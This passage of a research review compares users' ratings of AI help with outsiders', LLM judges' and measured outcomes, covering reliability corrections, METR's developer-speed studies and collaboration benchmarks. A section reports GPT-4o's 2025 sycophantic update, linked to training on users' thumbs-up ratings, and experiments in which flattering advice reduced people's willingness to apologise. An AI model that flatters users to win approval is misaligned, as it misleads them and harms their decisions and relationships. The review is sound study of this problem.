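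Small differences can still affect how many assessors a study needs. In the experiment with the deleted word, detecting which list was better would have taken 24 owners or 43 other assessors. In an experiment that swapped a few results, it would have taken 191 owners or 322 others. In another, which inserted two lower-ranked results near the top, it would have taken 60 of either.

Chouldechova and Mease designed one experiment to rule out the possibility that owners preferred the better list because they remembered seeing it on Google. Both lists used results from further down the ranking, and owners still did significantly better. However, the "better" list was the one closer to Google's own ranking, which is right on average but not for every query.

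The sixth experiment tested a change that Google was considering. Other assessors disliked it, while owners were roughly neutral, and the difference was significant. The owners' view was closer to how people behaved when Google tried the change on live traffic, though readers cannot check this because Chouldechova and Mease could not publish the details. They also cite an earlier study by Voorhees, which found that ownership had little effect on how search systems ranked against each other.

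If users rate their own conversations better than outsiders do because they know what they wanted, telling outsiders the user's goal should improve their ratings. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested part of this idea in *Contextualized Evaluations*. They took queries such as "Is coffee good for you?" and generated details about the person asking, such as whether they have high blood pressure. Evaluators then compared two models' answers with or without these details.

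LLM judges agreed with each other 8 to 11 percentage points more often when they saw the details, even though the models being judged had written their answers without seeing them. Human evaluators' agreement rose by 3 to 5 points, which was not statistically significant. The details also reversed the LLM judges' preference in all three pairs of models. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash beat GPT-4o by 53% to 39% without the details, but GPT-4o won by 54% to 46% with them. Human evaluators preferred the same model in each pair with and without the details.

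Because the details were invented, there was no real user's rating to compare against. The experiment shows that knowing a goal can change an outsider's judgment, but not that it brings that judgment closer to the user's.

### Effort and later use

Users also put effort into an interaction that outsiders only read about. If this effort causes the gap, users' ratings should fall more than outsiders' as waiting, retyping and correcting increase, even when the result stays the same.

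HALIE can't establish this, because the models that required more editing also wrote different summaries. A direct test would randomly assign people to versions of an assistant that differ only in how much effort they require from the user. One version could ask the airline traveller for her booking code once, and another could ask three times before making the same change. If users rated the second version lower but people reading the transcripts rated both about the same, it would be hard to explain the difference by anything other than the extra effort.

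A user may also learn more about an output by acting on it outside the chat, as the professionals in the study by Hayati and colleagues often did. If this later use affects ratings, outsiders' scores should match a user's immediate rating better than her rating after a week of using the output. Outsiders who can see what happened to the output should also match users' ratings better than those who see only the chat.

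### Different questions and different standards

Some of the gap can come from raters answering different questions, as when HALIE compared helpfulness with consistency. Where this is the cause, the gap should shrink when all raters answer the same question about the same thing.

Users and outside readers can interpret the same question differently. A user would answer "How satisfied are you with this conversation?" from her own experience, but an outside reader could give his own opinion of the text or guess how satisfied the user was. Chouldechova and Mease avoid this ambiguity by asking everyone to judge from the position of the person who made the query.

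Some raters are also stricter than others, even when they agree about which sessions were better. If strictness explains a difference in their scores, most of that difference disappears when researchers subtract each rater's average.

The same problem affects labels. In the study by Li and colleagues, 38% of the emotions that LLMs chose matched the author's, the same share as for strangers with the author's background. But the LLMs found 50% of the emotions that authors reported, while the strangers found only 29%. The LLMs' group verdicts included more emotions, which may reflect a lower threshold for choosing an emotion more than a better understanding of the authors.

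Subtracting a rater's average requires several ratings from that person. If each user rates only one session, researchers can't tell a strict user's 2 from a generous user's 2 after a terrible session. They could address this by also asking every user to rate the same few transcripts of other people's sessions. Someone who rates all of these a point lower than everyone else does is probably strict about her own session too.

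### Reliability as a ratio of variances

Even when the information, question and standards stay the same, ratings vary somewhat by chance. Psychologists therefore model a rating as a true score plus random error. The true score is the average of the ratings a person would give if she could rate the same session many times afresh. A true score can still be inaccurate, because she could be consistently wrong about whether the assistant helped.

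Reliability is then a ratio of variances:

R = σ²_T / (σ²_T + σ²_E),

where σ²_T is the variance of the true scores across sessions and σ²_E is the variance of the errors. If these are 0.7 and 0.3, reliability is 0.7.

Reliability depends on the sessions as well as the raters. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) point out in *The reliability paradox* that reliability falls when the things being measured differ less, even if the error stays the same. Suppose that an assistant improves until nearly all its sessions are good, and the variance of the true scores drops from 0.7 to 0.2. If the error variance stays at 0.3, reliability falls from 0.7 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. Since users' ratings tend to cluster near the top of the scale, this could be a common problem.

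Hedge and colleagues estimated the reliability of laboratory tasks by having people repeat them three weeks later. If users rate an interaction only once, researchers have to assume a value for the reliability of those ratings.

### How noise hides agreement

Random errors weaken the observed correlation between two sets of ratings by a predictable amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_user × R_outsider).

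Suppose that the true correlation between users' and outsiders' views is 0.8 and that users' ratings have a reliability of 0.7, which is an assumption. For outsiders, one can borrow the estimates for satisfaction by Müller and colleagues, 0.30 for one reader and 0.69 for the average of about five. With one reader, the observed correlation would be

0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.30) ≈ 0.37.

With about five readers, it would be

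0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.69) ≈ 0.56.

The next table gives the results for other true correlations, with the same assumption about users.

| True correlation | One outsider | Average of about five | Outsiders without random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

Users and outside readers can therefore agree substantially even when the observed correlation between their scores is low. An observed correlation of about 0.36 could come from a single reader whose scores are noisy but whose underlying view is close to the users', or from a panel of five readers whose shared view is much further from the users'.

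Adding readers moves a study to the right in the table but not up, because averaging can't add information that none of the readers has. If a hundred people read about the funeral and all infer sadness, their average is perfectly reliable but still misses the pride the writer felt.

The formula can predict real data quite accurately. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used 80 people's ratings of language learners' fluency. Reliability was 0.371 for one rater and 0.979 for the group's consensus. If the rater and the group judge the same thing, their true correlation is 1, and the formula predicts an observed correlation of 0.60. The measured value was 0.62.

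### What noise could explain in the existing studies

Researchers can also reverse the formula, dividing an observed correlation by √(R_user × R_outsider) to estimate the true one. For the 0.47 that Yeo and Jaidka found, the estimate depends heavily on the reliabilities. Yeo and Jaidka calculated how consistent their readers were with each other but did not publish the result.

If each of their readers was as reliable as Müller and colleagues' readers were on satisfaction, the average of two readers would have a reliability of about 0.46. Assuming a reliability of 0.7 for the writers' ratings, the true correlation would then be about 0.83. If each reader's reliability was 0.6 instead, the average would have a reliability of 0.75 and the true correlation would be about 0.65. The readers may therefore have understood the writers well but rated inconsistently, or they may have missed a good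 deal.

The same reasoning applies roughly to the rank correlation of 0.38 between GPT-6 Astra's scores and professionals' ratings, since the formula is for ordinary correlations. If the true correlation were 0.8, the two reliabilities would have to multiply to about 0.23, for example 0.5 for the users and 0.45 for the model. If the users' reliability was 0.7 and the model was perfectly consistent, the true correlation would be only about 0.45. Noise can explain most of the gap only if the users' ratings and the model's scores were both quite unreliable.

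A language model can be unreliable too, since it may score the same session differently on another run or after a small change in the prompt. To account for this, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which compared models' and people's judgements of whether images looked authentic, estimated the models' reliability from the agreement among ten variants. It then combined this estimate with people's reliability to calculate the highest correlation one could expect between the two sets of judgements. But a perfectly consistent judge can still be a bad one, such as Judge A, which always answers 5.

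Noise sometimes explains little of the difference. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a model's scores for how safe a street looked correlated at 0.262 with people's ratings. People rated the images very inconsistently, and a single rating had a reliability of only 0.138. But each image had about seven ratings on average, which reduced the noise. Correcting for the rest raised the correlation only to 0.355, so the model's scores still did not reflect most of what people's ratings had in common.

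### When the correction misleads

Correlations corrected for measurement noise can be very unstable when reliability is low. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) simulated data with a true correlation of 0.80 and as much noise as laboratory tests of self-control typically have. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about a tenth were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

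Another problem is that some disagreement isn't random. Charles Spearman, the psychologist who introduced the correction in 1904, responded to this objection in *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data* (1910). His critics accepted the formula for accidental errors but argued that differences between psychological measurements often aren't accidental. Johnson (1950) showed that if two versions of a test measure slightly different things, comparing them makes the test look less reliable than it is, so the correction inflates the result.

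Researchers would also exaggerate how closely outsiders agree with users if they estimated the reliability of users' ratings by comparing different users of one agent. Two customers who attempt the same τ-bench task have separate conversations and may want different things from an agent, so part of their disagreement is real, but this method would treat it all as error. A second rating by the same user is a better basis for the estimate.

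The formula also assumes that the errors in the two sets of scores are unrelated. A user who arrives in a bad mood may swear at the assistant and rate it low, and a reader who sees the swearing may lower his score too, although the assistant did nothing differently. Shared errors like this can make agreement look stronger than it is.

Instead of correcting the correlation, researchers can report it next to the highest correlation that a judge could reach. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates this ceiling as the correlation between a perfect predictor and the human ratings, and allows some items to have noisier ratings than others. For example, raters may all agree that a disastrous conversation was bad but differ widely over a mediocre one. The square of the ceiling estimates how well the ratings would correlate with a second set of ratings for the same items, so researchers can check the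 ceiling by collecting a second set.

### A design that isolates perspective

A study could separate most of these causes by changing one thing at a time. Everyone would answer the same question about the same sessions, for example, "From the position of the person who made the request, how satisfactory was this session?" Users would answer right after the session and again from the transcript some weeks later. One group of outsiders would see only the output, a second would see the whole trace, and a third would see the trace and a statement of the user's goal that the user wrote before the session.

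| Comparison | What a difference would show | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders with the output and outsiders with the trace | What the process reveals | Siro and colleagues, who added only the user's next message |
| Outsiders with the trace and outsiders who also know the goal | The effect of knowing what the user wanted | Malaviya and colleagues, with invented users |
| Outsiders who know the goal and users who rate from the transcript | The effect of memories, unstated knowledge and personal standards | Chouldechova and Mease, with lists of search results |
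| Users' immediate ratings and their later ratings | The effect of having just been through the session, of later use and of noise | None of these three studies |

The researchers would compare each group of outsiders with the users' immediate ratings, in both level and correlation. Each group would need the same number of outsiders per session. Otherwise, the average of five readers who saw only the output could correlate better with the users' ratings than the score of one reader who saw everything, only because the average is less noisy.

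Suppose outsiders who see the trace of the traveller's session give it a 4, and those who also know she wanted to finish quickly give it a 2. Her low rating then reflected a goal the transcript didn't show. If the outsiders who know her goal also give it a 4, and she gives it a 4 herself when she reads the transcript a month later, her low rating more likely came from irritation at the time. If she still gives it a 2, she may know something she never wrote down, or she may be a strict rater. Comparing her ratings with everyone else's on a few shared transcripts would help to distinguish these last two explanations.

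One traveller's change of mind could also be noise, so the study would need many users and an estimate of how much ratings vary on their own. To estimate this variation, some users could rate their session again the next day, without the transcript. Users who rate again too soon may repeat the answer they remember, while those who wait too long may have learned how things turned out.

Chouldechova and Mease come closest to this design, since owners and strangers judged the same results under the same instruction. But the owners judged them after the original search, and nobody had recorded their satisfaction at the time. The experiments can therefore show the value of knowing what one was looking for, but not the effect of having just done the search.

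## When do users misjudge the help they received?

An LLM judge that perfectly predicted users' ratings would also reproduce their mistakes. Users are most likely to be wrong when a question depends on something they could not see, such as how long a task would have taken without help. The clearest evidence comes from a 2025 experiment in which software developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Studies of other coding assistants and of flattering advice support the same conclusion, but less strongly, partly because the users' ratings and the outside measures often assessed different things.

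### Programmers' preferences and their speed

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, compared benchmark scores, programmers' speed and programmers' preferences in one experiment. They gave 243 programmers, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short coding problems as they could. A control group of 39 worked without a model. Each of the others used one of seven models, which either autocompleted their code or answered questions in a chat window. Hidden tests checked whether each solution worked.

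The models are long out of date, so the results are useful mainly for comparing the measures. The table combines the autocomplete and chat versions of each model, except for GPT-4o, which had only a chat version.

| | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task, compared with no model (seconds) | +10 | −64 | −78 | −60 |
| Helpfulness, rated by users (out of 10) | 4.19 | 3.3 | 5.09 | 6.9 |
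| Autocomplete suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% | none offered |
| Chat replies from which users copied code | 29% | 27% | 35% | not reported |

Programmers tended to work faster with models that scored higher on benchmarks, but the gains were not proportional. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than the chat version of CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, a static benchmark of coding problems, and its users finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. No model significantly changed the number of problems people solved.

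Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance. Most of the mismatch comes from CodeLlama-34b. Programmers worked faster with it than with CodeLlama-7b, but they rated it less helpful, accepted fewer of its suggestions and copied slightly less of its code. They worked faster with GPT-3.5 than with either CodeLlama model, and also preferred it on every measure. The evidence about CodeLlama-34b is also uncertain, because neither the difference in acceptance rate between the two CodeLlama models (p = 0.19) nor the time CodeLlama-34b saved over working alone (p = 0.12) was statistically significant.

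Users had good reasons to dislike CodeLlama-34b. Its chat replies took about 10 seconds, twice as long as those of GPT-3.5 or CodeLlama-7b. Asked how the autocomplete could improve, users mentioned a lack of context in 54% of answers about CodeLlama-34b, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. Some of CodeLlama-34b's suggestions were in the wrong programming language. A programmer can find an assistant irritating and still finish sooner with it, so a low helpfulness rating doesn't necessarily mean the user misjudged their speed. Each person also used only one model, so nobody could compare it with another.

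How often programmers kept the suggestions they accepted matched their speed better. They kept suggestions from CodeLlama-34b more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, and Mozannar and colleagues take this as support for their productivity results. But people who accept only one suggestion in 20 may be choosing the obviously good ones, which they are more likely to keep.

### Whether AI saved time

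*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of programmers' speed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI. When they allowed it, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

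The researchers defined the effect of AI as

S = (expected time with AI allowed) / (expected time with AI disallowed) − 1.

The study estimated how AI changed completion time with a regression that used the developers' forecasts to adjust for task difficulty. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers' forecasts implied 76 minutes with it, and their estimates after the study implied 80. The regression estimate was 119 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 102 to 139.

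The measured times also came from the developers, who logged how long they spent on each task. Screen recordings largely confirmed these logs. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the developers' logged times. The developers therefore knew how long their tasks had taken, but they misjudged how long the same tasks would have taken without the model's help, which nobody had observed.

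The slowdown would also have been hard to notice from experience. Developers averaged about nine tasks with AI and seven without, and the tasks took anywhere from minutes to hours, so a developer could easily miss a difference of a fifth. The developers' final estimate of the time saved (20%) was close to their original forecast (24%), so they may have kept their initial belief.

Outside experts were even less accurate than the developers. According to a description of the study, 34 economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%. These were forecasts, so they do not show how well someone who watched the recordings would have judged the effect. But they give no reason to trust an outsider's opinion over a developer's when a measurement is available.

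The slowdown itself may be specific to large, mature projects that developers know well. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues randomly assigned 96 Google engineers to work with or without AI and estimated that it made them about 21% faster, with a wide confidence interval. A developer there who believed that AI saved a fifth of their time might have been right.

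### What changed in METR's follow-up

METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools. It included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

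METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers these data very weak evidence of how much. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The estimates therefore probably leave out many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

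Developers' own time records also became less reliable. Some now ran an AI agent on one task while they worked on something else, so it was unclear how much time to count for each task.

The 2025 result is good evidence that experienced people can misjudge time saved. But METR does not report a new comparison between developers' beliefs and their measured times, so the result does not establish that developers still overestimate the benefit. If newer tools do save time, a developer who says so is right about that, but may still misjudge how much.

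Developers' forecasts of how much time AI will save may also be too optimistic overall but still rank tasks usefully. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the newer data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Counting output avoids asking anyone what might have happened without AI, but it can also mislead. In the first study, developers wrote 47% more code with AI for each hour that they expected a task to take without it, though the difference was not statistically significant. The amount of code would have made AI seem helpful on tasks that it slowed down.

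The same problem affects a more recent estimate for the AI company Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this that AI more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree.

### Approval as a training signal

Users' ratings can also affect how a model behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users or flatter them. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

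OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. One update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

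OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode doesn't show what effect the thumbs data would have had alone. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because users may give one when an answer is good or when it only tells them what they wanted to hear.

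Before the release, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated evaluations also generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

The automated evaluations also failed to detect the problem, partly because none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The expert testers had talked to the model themselves, so their doubts were first-person judgements too. Unlike ordinary users, they knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave. After the release, OpenAI recognised the problem partly from user feedback. It would therefore be wrong to describe this as a case where users were mistaken and outsiders were right.

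Users may also misjudge help because they rate it after too little experience of the model. One flattering answer can be pleasant, but a month of them could make someone doubt the assistant's praise. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would still rely on users' judgement, but they would have more experience to base it on.

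### Advice about a quarrel

OpenAI did not report how often the update led users to act badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested the effects of agreeable advice in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. They published the results in *Science* in March 2026 as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Their 2025 preprint covered two of the three experiments.

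In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had sided against the poster in each case, while GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either an agreeable reply or a critical one in a similar style, without knowing the forum's verdict.

In the third experiment, participants talked with GPT-4o for eight turns about a quarrel from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

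The table shows the estimated effect of receiving agreeable instead of critical advice, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | First imagined-quarrel experiment | Second imagined-quarrel experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

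All these effects were statistically significant. Participants gave higher ratings to the advice that left them less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. When they wrote to the other person, 50% of those who received agreeable advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received critical advice.

The forum's verdicts on the imagined quarrels are an imperfect outside standard, because they reflect the views of one online community whose members had read only the poster's side of the story. Cheng and colleagues found similar results when they used crowd workers' judgements as the standard. However, participants in these experiments rated a reply to someone else's problem while imagining that the problem was their own, so their ratings are not quite first-person.

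Participants in the live chat, by contrast, had a personal stake, but nobody independently judged who had been right. Some of them may have behaved reasonably, in which case the critical model gave them bad advice. The experiment shows that people prefer an assistant that takes their side and that such an assistant makes them surer of themselves, but it can't show how many of them were wrong to rate it highly.

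None of the experiments included neutral advice for comparison, so the differences in the table could come from people liking the agreeable replies, disliking the critical ones, or both. Cheng and colleagues found that people often interpreted neutral replies as agreement. The researchers also measured intentions immediately afterwards and did not check later whether anyone had repaired a relationship.

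The agreeable model's behavior was realistic, however. In a separate test on 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, 11 language models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

Users may also find it hard to recognise such advice as biased. Participants described the agreeable and critical models as objective about equally often, which Stanford University (2026) presented as a sign that people could not tell when an AI was too agreeable. One possible reason is that the replies seldom stated outright that the user was right. For example, when someone had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed, the reply described this as "unconventional" and suggested that the motive was genuine. However, each participant saw only one kind of advice, and might have noticed the bias if they had seen both replies together.

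Participants' quality ratings also depended on who they thought had written the advice. In the second experiment, they rated the same replies 0.64 points higher when the researchers attributed them to a person instead of an AI. This difference is about as large as the effect of agreeable advice in the first experiment.

*Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues' reply to a letter about the study, acknowledges that the right human comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. Someone who wants comfort after a quarrel could reasonably value a reply that would be useless to someone deciding whether to apologise. Asking users about the "quality" of the advice doesn't distinguish between these purposes.

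### Who can answer which question

How much weight a user's rating deserves depends on what the question asks and what the user was in a position to know.

| Question | Best source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Was the interaction enjoyable? | The user | Outsiders have to infer the user's feelings |
| How much effort did it seem to take? | The user | A log shows time and keystrokes, but not strain |
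| Did it meet a personal need? | The user, sometimes at a later date | The user knows the need but may have to try the result first |
| Were the facts correct? | Someone who can check them | The user may have asked because they did not know |
| Did it save time? | A comparison with similar tasks done without help | The user sees only one of the two outcomes |
| Did it harm someone else? | The people affected, or a judge who has heard from them | The conversation usually contains only the user's account |

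Users' ratings of accuracy are more informative when users know the subject or can test the answer. A doctor who asks a model about a familiar drug can check the answer, while a patient who asks the same question may not be able to. Similarly, a customer who cannot see the database may be satisfied with a conversation that failed. However, even in HALIE's crosswords, where solvers could partly check the answers, the models ranked differently on helpfulness than on accuracy.

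Users are the best source on their own needs, but they can still be wrong about them. The airline traveller may be pleased with her new flight on Friday and discover on Saturday that it lands too late for her connection. She is still better placed to notice the problem than a reader of the transcript, because she is the one making the trip.

### When the outside standard misses the purpose

One could object that outside measures can be just as misleading, because they may leave out what the user wanted. The developers in METR's first study, for example, may have cared more about making their work easier than about finishing it sooner. If so, a tool that slowed them down could still have been the right choice.

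There is some evidence that AI made the developers' work feel easier. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that the developers did so only because they had misjudged its effect on their speed. But someone who believes that a tool saves a fifth of their time has reason to keep using it even if it doesn't make the work easier, so the developers' continued use is weak evidence about effort.

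The reply may therefore justify the developers' choice of tool, but the researchers had asked them how AI affected the time they needed, and their estimates of that were wrong.

There is also little evidence that the slowdown arose because developers used AI to do more within each task, such as writing extra tests, which would make a comparison of times unfair. If that were the reason, developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks should have been slowed down more than the others, but they were slowed down less. However, the groups were small and the answers relied on the developers' impressions.

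Becker and colleagues had only scattered comments about effort, so they could not tell whether AI had made the work easier for the developers even though it took longer. It would have helped to ask the developers to rate their effort after every task. Because the researchers had assigned AI to tasks at random, they could then have compared ratings with and without it instead of relying on developers to guess how tiring the same task would otherwise have been.

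## What do benchmarks of satisfaction and collaboration actually score?

Some benchmarks and training methods try to measure how satisfied users are, or how well they work with a model, as well as task success. Most of their scores come from software or a language model, and researchers often check those scores against ratings from people who only read the conversation. Ratings from people who took part in it are rarer, and they don't always cover the systems the benchmark compares.

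What a benchmark of satisfaction or collaboration can show depends on who interacts with the model, who scores the interaction, what the score covers, and whose judgement the researchers used to check the scorer.

### Five examples

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tests social skills. Two characters, each with a private goal, meet in a situation such as a negotiation. Language models usually play both characters, though people played some characters.

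*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) has agents work with a partner to plan trips, write the related-work sections of research papers and analyse data. The partner is a user simulator in one version and a person in the other. The agent and its partner share a workspace, and either can act without waiting for the other.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) is a training method that simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible reply and calculates a reward from the result. The reward combines the task outcome, a penalty for length and an LLM judge's rating of the interaction.

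*CollabBench* (2026) trains and tests agents in cooperative games. Their partners are simulated players who vary in the Big Five personality traits, which include extraversion and agreeableness.

Wang and colleagues built PersTurnBench from their satisfaction data. The benchmark puts new models' responses into recorded conversations and predicts how the original user would have rated those responses.

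| Benchmark or method | Who interacts | Who scores | What the score covers | Check on the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA | Mostly two language models | GPT-4 and annotators | Goal completion and six other social qualities | Annotators who read the episodes |
| Collaborative Gym, simulated | An agent and a user simulator | Software and LLM judges | The product and who takes the initiative | Human ratings of small samples |
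| Collaborative Gym, real | An agent and 99 people | Mainly the participants | The product and satisfaction | None needed for participants' own satisfaction |
| CollabLLM | A model and a user simulator, then 201 people | Software and an LLM judge, then the participants | Task result, length and interactivity, then satisfaction and time | The study with real users |
| *CollabBench* | An agent and a simulated player | Automated scores | Game results, helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy | Experts who checked the simulated players, and a study with 15 participants |
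| PersTurnBench | Nobody interacts with the tested models | A language model | Predicted satisfaction with one response | The original participants' ratings of the original responses |

SOTOPIA mainly scores whether a character achieved its goal, and it isn't presented as a measure of user satisfaction. Annotators who know the character's goal can often tell from the text whether it was met. They would be less reliable judges of how a real participant felt.

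CollabLLM provides the strongest evidence that a reward from simulated conversations can help real users. In its study of 201 people, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. These people had no part in the reward, so their ratings are an independent test of it.

The trained models in *CollabBench* scored 19.5% higher than the base models on efficiency and 24.4% higher on the affective measures (helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy). But these gains come from games with simulated players. A study with 15 participants can detect only large differences in how people experience two agents.

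### Users' ratings in Collaborative Gym

Collaborative Gym's study with real users covers 150 sessions, 50 for each task, all with an agent based on GPT-4o. After each session, participants rated the result and their satisfaction with the collaboration. They also compared the result with what an agent had produced alone from their initial request.

| | Travel planning | Related work | Data analysis |
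|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the result, rated by participants (0 to 1) | 0.788 | 0.604 | 0.804 |
| Participants who preferred the joint result | 86% | 66% | 74% |
| Satisfaction with the collaboration (out of 5) | 3.78 | 3.06 | 4.06 |
| Balance of initiative (0 to 1) | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Sessions that produced a result, real users | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sessions that produced a result, simulated users | 74% | 97% | 89% |

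Participants may have preferred the joint results partly because they had helped to make them. Those results could also draw on wishes that participants mentioned only during the session. That is an advantage of collaboration, but someone who had not done the work would be a useful second judge.

An LLM judge also gave the related-work sections an average score of 0.660, slightly above the participants' 0.604. Similar averages don't show that the judge and the participants scored the same sections highly. The judge's rubric covers citations, coverage, organisation and style, and any section with fewer than five different citations automatically gets the lowest score. In a check on 20 sections, the judge's scores correlated with human evaluations at 0.79.

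A rubric like this can't include each writer's preferences about how to fit the literature together. Shao and colleagues attribute the low satisfaction on this task to such preferences, because participants often had to tell the agent step by step how to organise the papers.

To describe the process, the benchmark measures how evenly the two partners share the initiative. A language model labels each message as taking initiative or not. If the user wrote a share p of the messages that took initiative and the agent wrote the rest, the balance is

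H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

H is 1 if each side takes half the initiative, 0.81 if the user takes three quarters, and 0 if either side takes none.

A more even balance isn't necessarily better. Participants were most satisfied with data analysis, where the balance was lower than in travel planning. Someone who wants to hand over a tedious job may be happiest when the agent takes most of the initiative. The labels are also only moderately reliable, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 between the model and two annotators on 60 messages. Shao and colleagues use the balance to audit the process, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a score of collaboration quality.

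The satisfaction scale has a similar problem. Its top answer describes an agent that communicates effectively all the time and is very helpful for the task. A participant whose agent was helpful but hard to follow has no obvious answer to choose.

Still, Shao and colleagues found that users' satisfaction with two versions of a system differed in travel planning, even though ratings of the result were similar. Professionals used the same agent in both versions, but one version made the person and the agent take turns. The results scored 0.81 with turn-taking and 0.84 without it. Satisfaction rose from 3.55 with turn-taking to 3.95 without it, a significant difference, and participants preferred the version without turn-taking 70% of the time. They said that in this version they could step in at any moment and the agent felt more like a teammate.

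### What the simulated version leaves out

Collaborative Gym compares agents based on four language models in simulation, where nobody rates satisfaction. Its main study with real users tested only one collaborative agent, so it can't show whether real users would rank the four models as the simulation does.

Shao and colleagues checked whether the simulated users looked realistic. Annotators judged their behaviour plausible in 90.3% of sampled sessions. When shown a simulated session next to a real one, annotators correctly identified the simulated one 56.9% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Errors followed a similar pattern in simulated and real sessions, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across error types.

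Yet the same kind of agent failed to deliver a travel plan in about a quarter of simulated sessions and in none of the real ones. Shao and colleagues attribute this to people making sure the task got finished. In τ-bench, by contrast, agents did better with most simulated customers than with people. A simulator that writes plausible messages can still make a task harder or easier than it would be with a real person.

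### Predicted satisfaction in PersTurnBench

PersTurnBench starts from better labels than most benchmarks because the 115 participants who held the original conversations rated each response, in a questionnaire after each conversation. They worked on set tasks, such as planning a trip or choosing a gift, but followed their own needs and preferences.

To predict these ratings, Wang and colleagues gave a small language model, Qwen3-8B, a summary of how each person had rated responses in other kinds of tasks. They then adjusted its scores to match the spread of that person's earlier ratings. The adjusted scores correlated at 0.36 with the participants' actual ratings, compared with 0.13 to 0.21 for judges given no information about the person.

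Much of this improvement may come from knowing who rates generously, since simply copying the person's rating of a similar earlier turn reached 0.33. But the benchmark compares models on the same users, and knowing that one user gives mostly 5s and another mostly 3s doesn't help predict which of two responses the same user would prefer.

The evaluator identifies dissatisfied turns better than the copied ratings do, with an F-score of 0.37 compared with 0.24. Flagging every turn as dissatisfied would give about 0.27, since roughly 16% of the turns in the full dataset were rated 3 or lower. The evaluator therefore has some ability to detect bad responses, but it is far from reliable.

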